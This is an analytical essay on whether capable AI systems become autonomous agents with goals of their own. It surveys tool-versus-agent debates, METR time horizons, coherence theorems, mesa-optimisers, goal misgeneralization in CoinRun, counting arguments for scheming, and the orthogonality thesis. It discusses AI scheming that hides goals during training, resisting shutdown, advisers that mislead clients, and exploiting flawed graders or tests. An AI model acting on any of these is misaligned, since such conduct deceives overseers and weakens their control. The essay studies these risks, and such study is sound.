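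People may also stop adding anything to a system's decisions. In "advanced chess", humans play with the help of computers. Gwern describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders, but later the computers proposed the moves and the humans picked among them. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click. In other fields a person may keep the formal right of approval but lose the time or skill to use it. Gwern sees signs of this in the American drone programme, which struggled to find enough operators.

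YouTube, for example, replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning, which took later effects into account. According to Gwern, the lead researcher called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The company chose the new system's objective, so the system could start steering people without aims of its own.

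People can also give systems more permission to act without any rivalry pushing them to. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described writing programs that answer a question, then letting them act with as little human input as possible once their answers proved reliable. He called the path from question-answerer to tool to agent a "natural progression". He said that learning to do this safely took long experience and many errors, and that he still got surprises.

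Drexler's reply about competition covers only some of these cases. He argues that a system able to make excellent strategic decisions could instead offer excellent options, and that a leader in a hurry could choose among them on instinct. Leaders can also approve a strategy in advance that allows very fast responses. This is plausible for generals and company boards, but much less so for the administrator's programs or for code review. Each decision there is small and nobody's authority seems to be at stake, but many such decisions can add up to a large one that no person considered.

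### Do agents become more intelligent?

Gwern also argues, more ambitiously, that a learner that can choose what to look at will learn more from the same effort. For example, an engineer might want to find the load, between 0 and 1,000 kg, at which a new kind of bracket breaks. With a plan fixed in advance, she needs 999 brackets to locate the breaking point to within a kilogram. If she tests at 500 kg, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, she needs only ten. Gwern cites theoretical results of the same form, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

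He finds such choices at every level of modern AI. Networks choose which parts of an input to focus on, training programs choose which examples to use next, and search algorithms choose network designs. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human Go games. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and reaching positions that had never occurred in human games.

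This is good evidence that choosing actions helps a system to learn, but most of these actions fall far short of autonomy. The halving procedure chooses its own experiments but can only break brackets. AlphaGo acted only on a simulated board, and after training by self-play it can advise a human player without making any moves itself. A system can therefore act during training without having permission to act afterwards, and Gwern's evidence is mainly about acting during training.

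He also offers a short proof that an agent can match any tool, because it can always decline to act, and will do better wherever acting helps. The proof holds for the best possible agent, if it has enough data to learn when not to act and if only task performance matters. But an actual agent can delete a company's records, which a tool can only recommend.

### A dangerous answer

A tool's answers can be dangerous even if the tool has no permission to act on them. In passages that Gwern quotes, Bostrom describes software that searches for any plan that satisfies a formal criterion. A powerful enough search might return a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and removing anyone who could interrupt the work. A catastrophe could follow when someone, or the software itself, carries out the plan. Bostrom adds that a sophisticated search has to manage its own resources and choose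 what to explore next, so it may begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it to. In that case, he thinks developers would do better to build an agent on purpose, because they could then see more easily which criteria govern its behaviour.

The forum post *Tools versus agents* describes a tool that is asked to "prevent human suffering" and returns two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone would reject the first plan. A long plan that looks like the second but has some of the effects of the first poses a harder problem, especially if people follow it without understanding each step.

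A tool could also present its plans misleadingly, and Drexler's work on advice deals with this danger. Let V be the value of a plan if the client follows it. Developers can train an adviser on results, so that its score is

P(client accepts) × V

or they can score it on V alone, the value of the plan on condition that the client follows it. Suppose a plan is worth 10, and that 40% of clients would accept it after a frank description and 90% after a misleading one. Training on results gives the frank description a score of 4 and the misleading one 9, so it favours deception. With the conditional score, both descriptions get 10, and misleading the client gains nothing.

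This removes one incentive to manipulate, if developers use the conditional score. Drexler admits that the market may push them not to, since an adviser that tells people what they like to hear can attract more customers. He also says the conditional score doesn't prevent bad plans. If V leaves out something important, as the simulator left wind out of the bridge design, the tool will recommend a harmful plan even when its description is frank. Bostrom's objection is therefore partly about bad evaluators, and giving the tool no power to act only ensures that a person has a chance to notice a bad plan.

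### What language models changed

Drexler's 2015 report also proposed making systems safer by limiting what they know. Developers would build a superintelligent learner with almost no knowledge and then teach it a single speciality. An expert in hypersonic aircraft that had never learned language or politics would lack the knowledge to plan anything against people.

Language models took the opposite route, learning from an enormous range of text before anyone specialised them. Drexler reviewed his 2019 report in 2023 and thought its general picture had held up well. Companies were adapting models to particular jobs, and a single general model could translate, summarise and write code as separate services. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful all-purpose agent would be worth more than a set of specialised ones.

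But he conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent would be far more complicated to build than a set of services. He now thought that general agents might be more directly within reach, and that people would probably build them. He also conceded that a model without goals of its own can still play the role of a system that has them, even the worst ones, if a user's instructions lead it to. Millions of people could now make an agent by writing instructions and a loop.

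### Time horizons and adoption

Self-sufficiency is the kind of autonomy with the best measurements. METR gives AI agents tasks that it has also timed with skilled people, and looks at how the agents' success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The relationship is roughly

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and k sets how steeply success falls. The time horizon h is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time.

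METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. GPT-4 could already run in a loop with tools, so most of the growth since then must come from better models and better software around them.

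If k is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon will succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. A firm may need 99%, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can take over four-hour jobs. The hours are how long the tasks take humans, and the agent may take much less time or more. Most of the tasks come from software work and have a clear goal that a computer can score. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so its test can no longer show how long the best agents' horizons are.

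A time horizon also doesn't measure how much an agent is allowed to do without approval. The agents work without approval because METR lets them do so in its test environment. A company could use the agent with the longest horizon and still require a person to approve every command.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. This trend fits Gwern's prediction and runs against Özkural's advice to leave autonomy out. However, only 37% of firms reported any effect on their operating profit. Firms may be adopting agents because they expect gains later or fear falling behind, and either would put pressure on their rivals. The survey is therefore better evidence that firms want agents than that agents already outperform other ways of using the same models. Firms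 that are "scaling" agents may also give them very different levels of access, from a search tool to the company's accounts.

None of this shows that capable systems have to be autonomous. If firms let systems act without approval because it saves time, faster review tools would weaken that reason. Insurers or courts could also make unapproved actions more expensive, and the break-ins by agents under test in 2026 gave them a reason to do so.

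To show that autonomy is necessary, someone would have to find that supervision makes the work worse. A firm could test this by giving the same coding agent the same hundred jobs twice, once with the line in its program that requires approval and once without it. If the software was equally good and the supervised runs only took longer, letting the agent act without approval would be a convenience. If the supervised runs failed at jobs that the others completed, for instance because the agent needed thousands of quick experiments and no reviewer could keep up, Gwern would be right about those jobs. Even then, the firm could let the agent experiment freely on a sealed copy of its systems and require approval only for the final change.

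## Whether general training gives a system goals of its own

A company that makes its coding agent wait for approval controls what the agent does, but learns little about what it would do without the check. If training has given the agent only skills, the approval step mostly guards against mistakes. But training may also have given the agent a goal that nobody assigned, and in that case the approval step may be the main thing stopping the agent from pursuing it. To tell these cases apart, we need some definition of what it means for a machine to have a goal.

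### When to say that a machine has a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. This standard is undemanding because nobody has to find the goal inside the machine. Dennett called treating a system as something with beliefs and goals the intentional stance, and distinguished it from explaining the system by its physics or its design. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its code, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen because that helps it win.

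In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turn this standard into a number. They predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a particular outcome with some degree of competence, then calculate how much better that prediction is than a random guess.

In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse is after the cheese gives an 80% chance to the move towards it. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually did, minus the same quantity for a coin flip:

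0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and so does one whose movements don't affect whether it gets the cheese. The maximum rises with the number of decisions, since a long series of well-aimed choices is better evidence of a goal than one choice. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success.

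The score depends on which goal the researcher tests for. A mouse that always turns left scores 0 for pursuing cheese and 0.69 for pursuing the left-hand side. A thermostat would get the maximum score for keeping a room warm. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to classes of possible goals, for cases such as a recommender system suspected of influencing its users in an unknown way. But if the class includes a goal for every possible pattern of behaviour, any perfectly predictable system will get a high score for at least one goal.

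### What the coherence theorems leave open

Some people have tried to argue that any sufficiently capable system must have goals. They start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under the theorem, an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome.

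Someone who violates the conditions can lose money for nothing. If they will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and another to swap cocoa for tea, they can end up with the original cup and three pennies fewer. The AI researcher Rohin Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that anyone who departs from the theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. A very capable system would presumably avoid such losses. It would then behave like a maximiser, and proponents of the argument conclude that it would pursue goals.

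The last step doesn't follow. Drexler points out that a system that takes no actions also meets the conditions. So does one that values every outcome equally, and any system that acts only once, because it has no chance to be inconsistent.

Shah objects that for any behaviour, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to the exact history the behaviour produces and 0 to every other history. Even a robot that only twitches maximises such a function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to his essay, condenses his argument into two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system is goal-directed.

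Two twitching robots could both satisfy the theorem, though only one of them would be worrying. The first has its motors driven by a random number generator, while the second plans ahead to twitch as much as possible over the coming years. An observer might see no difference until someone tried to unplug them. The first robot would then keep twitching, but the second would have a reason to resist.

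The *Comment* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that he misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends the claim in its title, which is weaker than the one Shah attacks. Such a force could come from developers, who would fix the tea, coffee and cocoa loop if they noticed it, and from training that scores a system by its results, which would penalise the wasted pennies.

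However, this explanation assumes that something in the process already rewards results. Consistency is useful if so, but the theorems don't show that such a reward exists. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly accepts Shah's point that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour, and treats how coherent systems would actually differ from incoherent ones as a separate question. To find out whether trained systems steer towards outcomes, we have to look at how people train them.

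### What a reward does to a network

Companies do train models on results. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the training program updates the network's parameters θ after each action a by the rule

θ_new = θ_old + η R ∇ ln π(a)

where R is the reward, η is a step size and π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took.

Suppose a network has a single parameter, θ, and moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, it moves right half the time. If it moves right and earns a reward of 1, an update with a step size of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. Two more rewarded moves to the right raise the probability to 71% and then 76%.

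In this rule, the reward is just a number by which the training program multiplies the update. The network never receives the reward as an input, and its one parameter stores a tendency to go right but not the reason for it. If the developer stops giving rewards and leaves the parameter unchanged, the network will go right as often as before.

The AI alignment researcher Alexander Turner made this point about trained networks in general in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, but the network may or may not come to want reward.

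Drexler supports the distinction with examples from practice. When DeepMind trained agents on many Atari games, the games' scores were on different scales. The researchers couldn't add them up as if they measured a single kind of value, and had to keep adjusting them so that they worked as training signals. Developers also pool experience from many copies of an agent, so one copy may take actions that reduce its own reward but help the whole system learn.

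A system could still learn to seek reward. A single parameter cannot represent the concept of reward, but a large language model has learned about reinforcement learning from text and can represent how a grader is likely to judge an answer. If working out what the grader will accept earns more reward than working out what the user wanted, the update rule will strengthen the first habit. The two habits earn different rewards only when the grader is flawed.

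Drexler also questions the assumption that human-like skills bring human-like goals. People acquire both, but he thinks expecting the same of machines relies on facts about biology, such as evolution under competition and learning from individual experience. In his view, a system could learn an unlimited range of bounded tasks without developing anything like life goals. This is plausible when the tasks have little to do with one another, but less clear when developers reward a system for finishing long projects, which requires it to keep an aim as conditions change.

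### An optimiser inside the product

Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the main argument on the other side in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training searches for good parameters, and the network it produces might also run a search, scoring possible actions by some internal criterion and selecting the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its internal criterion could differ from the training objective, because training selects only for behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who plan for other goals and use contraception.

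They expect internal search to appear under certain conditions, and one of the most important is variety in the tasks. A network that has to solve a single maze with 20 junctions can store a list of 20 turns. Storing the turns for a million such mazes would take 20 million entries, while a short search procedure could solve them all. If training favours compact solutions, it will tend to favour the search. The network must also be large enough to represent a search procedure and have enough computing time to run it. Developers can reduce the pressure towards internal search by running the search outside the network, as AlphaEvolve does, or by keeping the task narrow.

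So general-purpose training may make internal goals more likely than narrow training would. This is probably the best argument for a link between generality and goal-directedness, and it doesn't assume that the network's goal is reward.

A network that can search for ways to reach a goal need not have a particular goal of its own. A route planner searches for a way to whatever address its user types in, and a language model might likewise plan for whatever its user asks. For a network to have its own goals, training would have to give it a criterion that stays the same across tasks.

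Hubinger and colleagues add three conditions for a system to hide such an aim. The system must have an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, understand that developers will change it if it performs badly, and expect that threat to end eventually. A system that meets these conditions would have a reason to behave well in training, whatever its objective.

### A coin at the end of the level

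The best-known early experiment on unintended goals used a simple video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

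The researchers had specified the reward correctly, and the agent had learned to play well. But in every training level, it earned the same reward whether it headed for the coin or for the right-hand end. A later study that followed the same approach used 100,000 levels, but even a million more would not have helped if the coin was always at the right-hand end.

More varied training helped. The failure became rarer as Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a larger share of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training. That was enough for the agent to go for coins anywhere in the level when tested. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, claims that a different training method solves the problem even though the coin stays on the right in every rewarded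 level. Its agent kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, but got no information about rewards there.

The experiment is good evidence that skill can carry over to a new setting while the intended goal does not, but much weaker evidence that the agent had a goal. The network may have represented the end of the level as a destination and planned a way there, or it may only have learned to move right and jump over things. Both would produce the same runs. In either case, an agent that reliably reaches the wall would probably score well for pursuing the wall on MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

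The agent learned a goal close to the one the researchers wanted, and a little variety in training corrected it. It didn't pick up an arbitrary goal, or behave well in training in order to do something else later. That is encouraging for video games, where developers can move a coin once they think of it. When developers train a general assistant, though, "the user's problem is solved" and "the user believes the problem is solved" will usually earn the same reward, and the developers may not think of every such pair.

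### Counting possible goals

In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the possibility that training could produce a scheming AI. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes such an AI as one that plans to escape, gain power and pursue ulterior motives while deceiving people into thinking that it shares their interests. One argument that training might produce a schemer is that there are so many ways to be one.

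1. Training produces a system that has goals and understands that it is in training.
2. If the system has a long-term goal that its developers would remove, it can protect that goal by performing well for now.
3. A schemer can therefore do well in training with almost any long-term goal, while a system that isn't scheming needs a goal close to what training rewards.
4. So among the systems that would do well in training, there are many more possible schemers than non-schemers.
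5. Nothing else about training strongly favours the non-schemers.
6. Training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

The first premise assumes much of what is in dispute, since a network with skills but no lasting goals isn't a schemer. The second premise depends on the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues listed. Belrose and Pope focus on the inference from the count to the probability.

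They argue that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise at all. Suppose developers train a network to tell cats from dogs and then test it on 1,000 new pictures. There are 2^1000 ways to label the new pictures, and a network could produce any of them after labelling every training picture correctly. Fewer than one in 10^160 of these labellings get at least 900 pictures right. If we judged by counting labellings, we would expect about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Trained networks often do far better, because training does not choose at random among everything that fits the data.

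This is the same mistake as assuming that the real world weights all problems equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of such arguments: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. For trained networks, the details of the data and training method usually provide some reason to expect one result over another.

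Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a slot for a goal, which training fills with one of a huge number of possible goals. Much like Dennett, they think goals are better understood as patterns in behaviour. If so, it is unclear what people who make the argument are counting.

Their reply defeats the strict version of the argument, which treats every possible goal as equally likely, but it leaves open how likely scheming is. Carlsmith's report also gives a looser version, in which the existence of many routes to scheming is a reason to take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid them. A defender could also count the parameter settings that produce each kind of system, rather than counting goals. This would take into account the preference for simple solutions that helps networks generalise. But that preference may not favour honesty, because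 an ulterior goal could be simpler to represent than everything the developers want. Nobody has a reliable way to make this count for a large model.

The CoinRun result partly supports both sides. Training produced an agent that pursued the wrong goal, which the training data did not rule out. But the levels and the network's own biases made that goal easy to learn, and a goal chosen at random from all possible goals would almost never be so close to the right one.

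### Testing language models for goals

Researchers can test language models for goals directly, but a model that fails to finish a task may either lack the ability or have it and not use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards the goal it is given. The study tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that each require several capabilities.

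Suppose a model can measure blocks accurately when that is its only task, and can stack them well. When asked to build the tallest stable tower, it measures each block once, carelessly, and starts building. If its skills were enough to build a 100 cm tower but it builds a 70 cm one, the shortfall comes from not using abilities it has. The study found that most of the models were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

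This finding concerns goals that people assign. A model that pursues assigned goals weakly is less likely to be pursuing a secret one strongly, but its effort could be weak because some other tendency is competing with the task. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since trained agents heavily on longer tasks.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks more closely at one agent. The researchers first checked its basic abilities and then changed its environment in controlled ways. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, as rotating a map might. It also handled tasks that required reaching one goal in order to reach another. It did worse as tasks got harder, and features that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task could mislead it.

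A system that held its goal firmly should ignore such decoys, so this agent held its goal only partially. Its behaviour was still goal-directed, because it kept steering towards an outcome when its circumstances changed.

The researchers combined these tests with probes, small programs that try to read information about the goal from the network's internal activity, both before and after the model reasons about its next step. This goes further than Dennett's standard requires. A probe might distinguish an agent that represents its destination from one that only has a habit of moving right, which nobody could do by watching the CoinRun agent's runs alone. Probes can also mislead, because a network may contain information that it never uses to choose its actions.

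### Consistent and erratic errors

If a capable model does something its developers didn't intend, it may be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or it may just be behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

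Bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when all the error comes from bias, to 1, when all of it comes from variance.

One study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. On all of them, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time, which doesn't look like a settled drive to stay switched on.

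Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the question's median were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, although average accuracy was similar. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may reason for longer when its reasoning has already become confused. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

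In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

Another experiment bears directly on Hubinger's internal optimisers. Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of

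f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

which is a bowl-shaped function with its minimum at b. They then let each network take its own steps from new starting points. Larger networks got closer to the minimum, but their bias fell faster than their variance. In other words, the networks learned where to go faster than they learned to keep to the path. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

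One reason to be careful with that conclusion is that error-incoherence is a ratio, which can rise even as a system becomes more reliable. For example, a software task might have a single test, scored 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the model passes with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p).

| Pass rate | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
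|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

The model in the last row is the most "incoherent" and also performs best. This arithmetic can't easily explain the result of the comparison within single questions, where accuracy hardly differed, but it matters for any claim that more capable models are more incoherent.

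The tasks also limit what the study could have found, because each one needs a known right answer and few of them let a model pursue anything else. If a model wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem, the method would count it as a success. Hägele and colleagues say that finding hidden goals remains important, and that their measure of bias isn't well defined for open-ended questions.

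The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect erratic behaviour. A language model that produces text or actions step by step is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next by a rule. Only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems optimise one fixed objective, so the researchers think it will take considerable effort to get one that does. This argument relies on numbers alone, so it has the same weakness as the counting argument for scheming. Useful programs are also a tiny fraction of all possible strings of text, yet training finds them. AI companies are also making a considerable effort, because an agent that keeps to its task is worth much more than one that drifts.

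Errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. One way to correct them is to average several answers, as Hägele and colleagues did with o4-mini on science questions. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, to about 1/32 with 32 answers, while bias didn't change. Averaging can't restore a file that an agent has deleted, but the agent can check its work and go back to fix mistakes, which reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards. The study's models came out in the first half of 2025. The time horizons that METR measures have since risen to many hours, and an agent could hardly complete half of such long tasks without catching and fixing many of its own mistakes. Recent agents are therefore probably more coherent than the study's models on tasks of a given length, though they may be just as erratic on tasks at the limit of their ability.

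A more coherent system would not necessarily have more goals of its own. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. They worry that it would come to dominate as models improve if the objective is badly specified, because better training reduces the variance and the first gap but does not correct the objective. A very capable and consistent system could then do the wrong thing every time because its developers had rewarded it for doing so.

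## Malevolence, indifference and misuse

A system that does the wrong thing every time can cause enormous harm without wanting to hurt anyone. The claim examined here is only that flexible design algorithms don't lead to malevolence. It is reassuring to the extent that the harms people fear require malevolence.

### Four sources of harm

- Malice is wanting harm for its own sake. A man who poisons his neighbour's dog out of spite gains nothing except the neighbour's distress, which is what he was after.
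- Harm can also be a means to something else. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, quotes an example of Russell's in which a superintelligent climate-control system has to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels. It concludes that the way to do so is to reduce the human population to zero.
- Indifference is giving harm no weight either way. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an AI system whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Its factories might poison a river. The poisoning wouldn't produce any paperclips, but nothing in the goal would count against it.
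- A malicious user can supply the intent. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who showed in 2022 that an AI system for designing medicines could easily be repurposed to propose thousands of potential chemical weapons.

A small calculation separates the first three. Let T be how well a plan serves the system's task and H the harm it does to other people, and suppose the system picks the plan with the highest value of

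T + wH

where w is the weight it gives to harm. A caring system has a negative w, a malevolent one has a positive w, and an indifferent one has w = 0.

| Plan | T | H | Total if w = −0.001 | Total if w = 0 | Total if w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Reckless | 10 | 1,000 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| Vicious | 5 | 2,000 | 3 | 5 | 25 |

The indifferent system does 1,000 units of harm for a gain of 0.1 on its task. The harm is a means if it produces the gain and a side effect if it merely accompanies it, but w is zero in both cases. A useful test of malice is whether a system gives up success at its task to do more harm. Only the malevolent system does this, giving up half its success to hurt more people.

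Most arguments for catastrophic risk assume that w is zero or close to it, because that is easier to defend. Developers often leave things out of objectives, as the bridge simulator left out wind, whereas a positive weight on harm would normally require somebody to want it there. Omohundro, who helped originate these arguments, wrote that AI systems would behave "like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources" unless their goals ruled this out. He meant that they would disregard other people, and his argument doesn't require them to enjoy hurting anyone. So Bentley may be right that nobody has evidence that a superintelligence would want to hurt us, but this would not affect three of the four sources.

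Misuse is the only one of these dangers that an algorithm's flexibility directly increases. A search that accepts any evaluator will accept a malicious one, and the person who writes it needs no special kind of AI. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Roman Yampolskiy considers the deliberate design of malevolent AI the strongest argument against sceptics, since engineers might fix any particular accident but could do nothing about someone who builds a dangerous system on purpose. That overstates the problem, because companies can restrict access to their models and defenders can use AI too. Still, a sceptic who shows that general-purpose algorithms are harmless by nature has not ruled out their misuse.

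### The orthogonality thesis

The weight w could in principle take any value at any level of intelligence. This is roughly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (one that a system pursues for its own sake). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess engine's score, the same search will play just as skilfully to lose.

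Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a system whose main goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they chose.

The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong goes further in *General Purpose Intelligence* and writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the system's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that checking them would cripple the system. He then argues that anyone who denies the remaining thesis must believe there is some goal G that no efficient system could pursue. They must also believe that a whole society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive would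 fail to build such a system, and could not even pursue G itself. That seems absurd for a goal like making paperclips, since people will work towards very strange ends if someone pays or threatens them enough.

This is a good argument that such systems could exist. Armstrong acknowledges that it doesn't prove we could build them, and that a real development team would aim for a small subset of possible goals. For designers, he thinks the thesis is mainly a warning not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

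One sceptical argument in Yampolskiy's survey holds that people have become less violent as they have become more advanced, so a superintelligence would be kinder still. Under the orthogonality thesis, that conclusion does not follow, but neither does the conclusion that great intelligence leads to hostility. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend a modest claim about what is possible and then rely on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI look more likely than the argument warrants. This criticism is fair, because a real system's goals depend on its training, which the thesis does not address.

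### Would a superintelligence notice its mistake?

Richard Loosemore rejects the idea of a brilliant system with a foolish goal. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses a hypothetical AI whose developers tell it to make people happy, and which responds by putting everyone on a drip of pleasure-inducing chemicals. He says we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

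He traces the scenario to an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, that the machine never questions its conclusions. A superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities uncertain and its searches incomplete. When its engineers protested about the drip, it would have to treat the protest as evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. Loosemore thinks it would then redesign itself to take more of the context into account. He also points out that nobody had built a general intelligence out of rigid logic, while about seven billion human brains worked by balancing many weak constraints.

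Loosemore was largely right about the design of AI systems. Language models are much closer to his networks of weak constraints than to logic engines, and they can explain well why people don't want the dopamine drip. But a machine can know what its engineers meant without having that as its goal. If its goal is to do what they intended, their protest shows that it has made a mistake, and Loosemore's argument works. If its goal is to raise some measure of pleasure, it can learn from the protest what the engineers want, but that has no bearing on the measure. Similarly, people who learn that evolution selected their ancestors for reproduction don't conclude that using contraception is an error.

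Loosemore is more persuasive about safeguards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had suggested that a machine whose goal was to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before checking. A system that followed this rule would not do so, because the rule sets what it must do first rather than giving it a quantity to maximise. The difficulty is training a system to follow such rules reliably.

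### Reflecting on goals

A more careful objection comes from two philosophers. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity.

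They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first premise is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. People can also reconsider the end. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that winning isn't the point and let the child win.

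A chess program that thinks only about the board will never seize a power station. To become dangerous, it has to think about the world outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a system that can have that thought could not also have the thought that some things matter more than winning.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the system could have both thoughts but would judge them by its current goal. If a paperclip maximiser considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would choose whichever goal would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it already has. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser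 adopts ecosystem protection, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser then changes its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

He grants his opponents one possible exception. If there are objective moral truths, and understanding them is enough to motivate anyone, a superintelligence might become good by discovering them. Bostrom had already answered that a system could plan superbly but lack whatever faculty such understanding requires. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who plans his life well but doesn't mind any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. We may call the man irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

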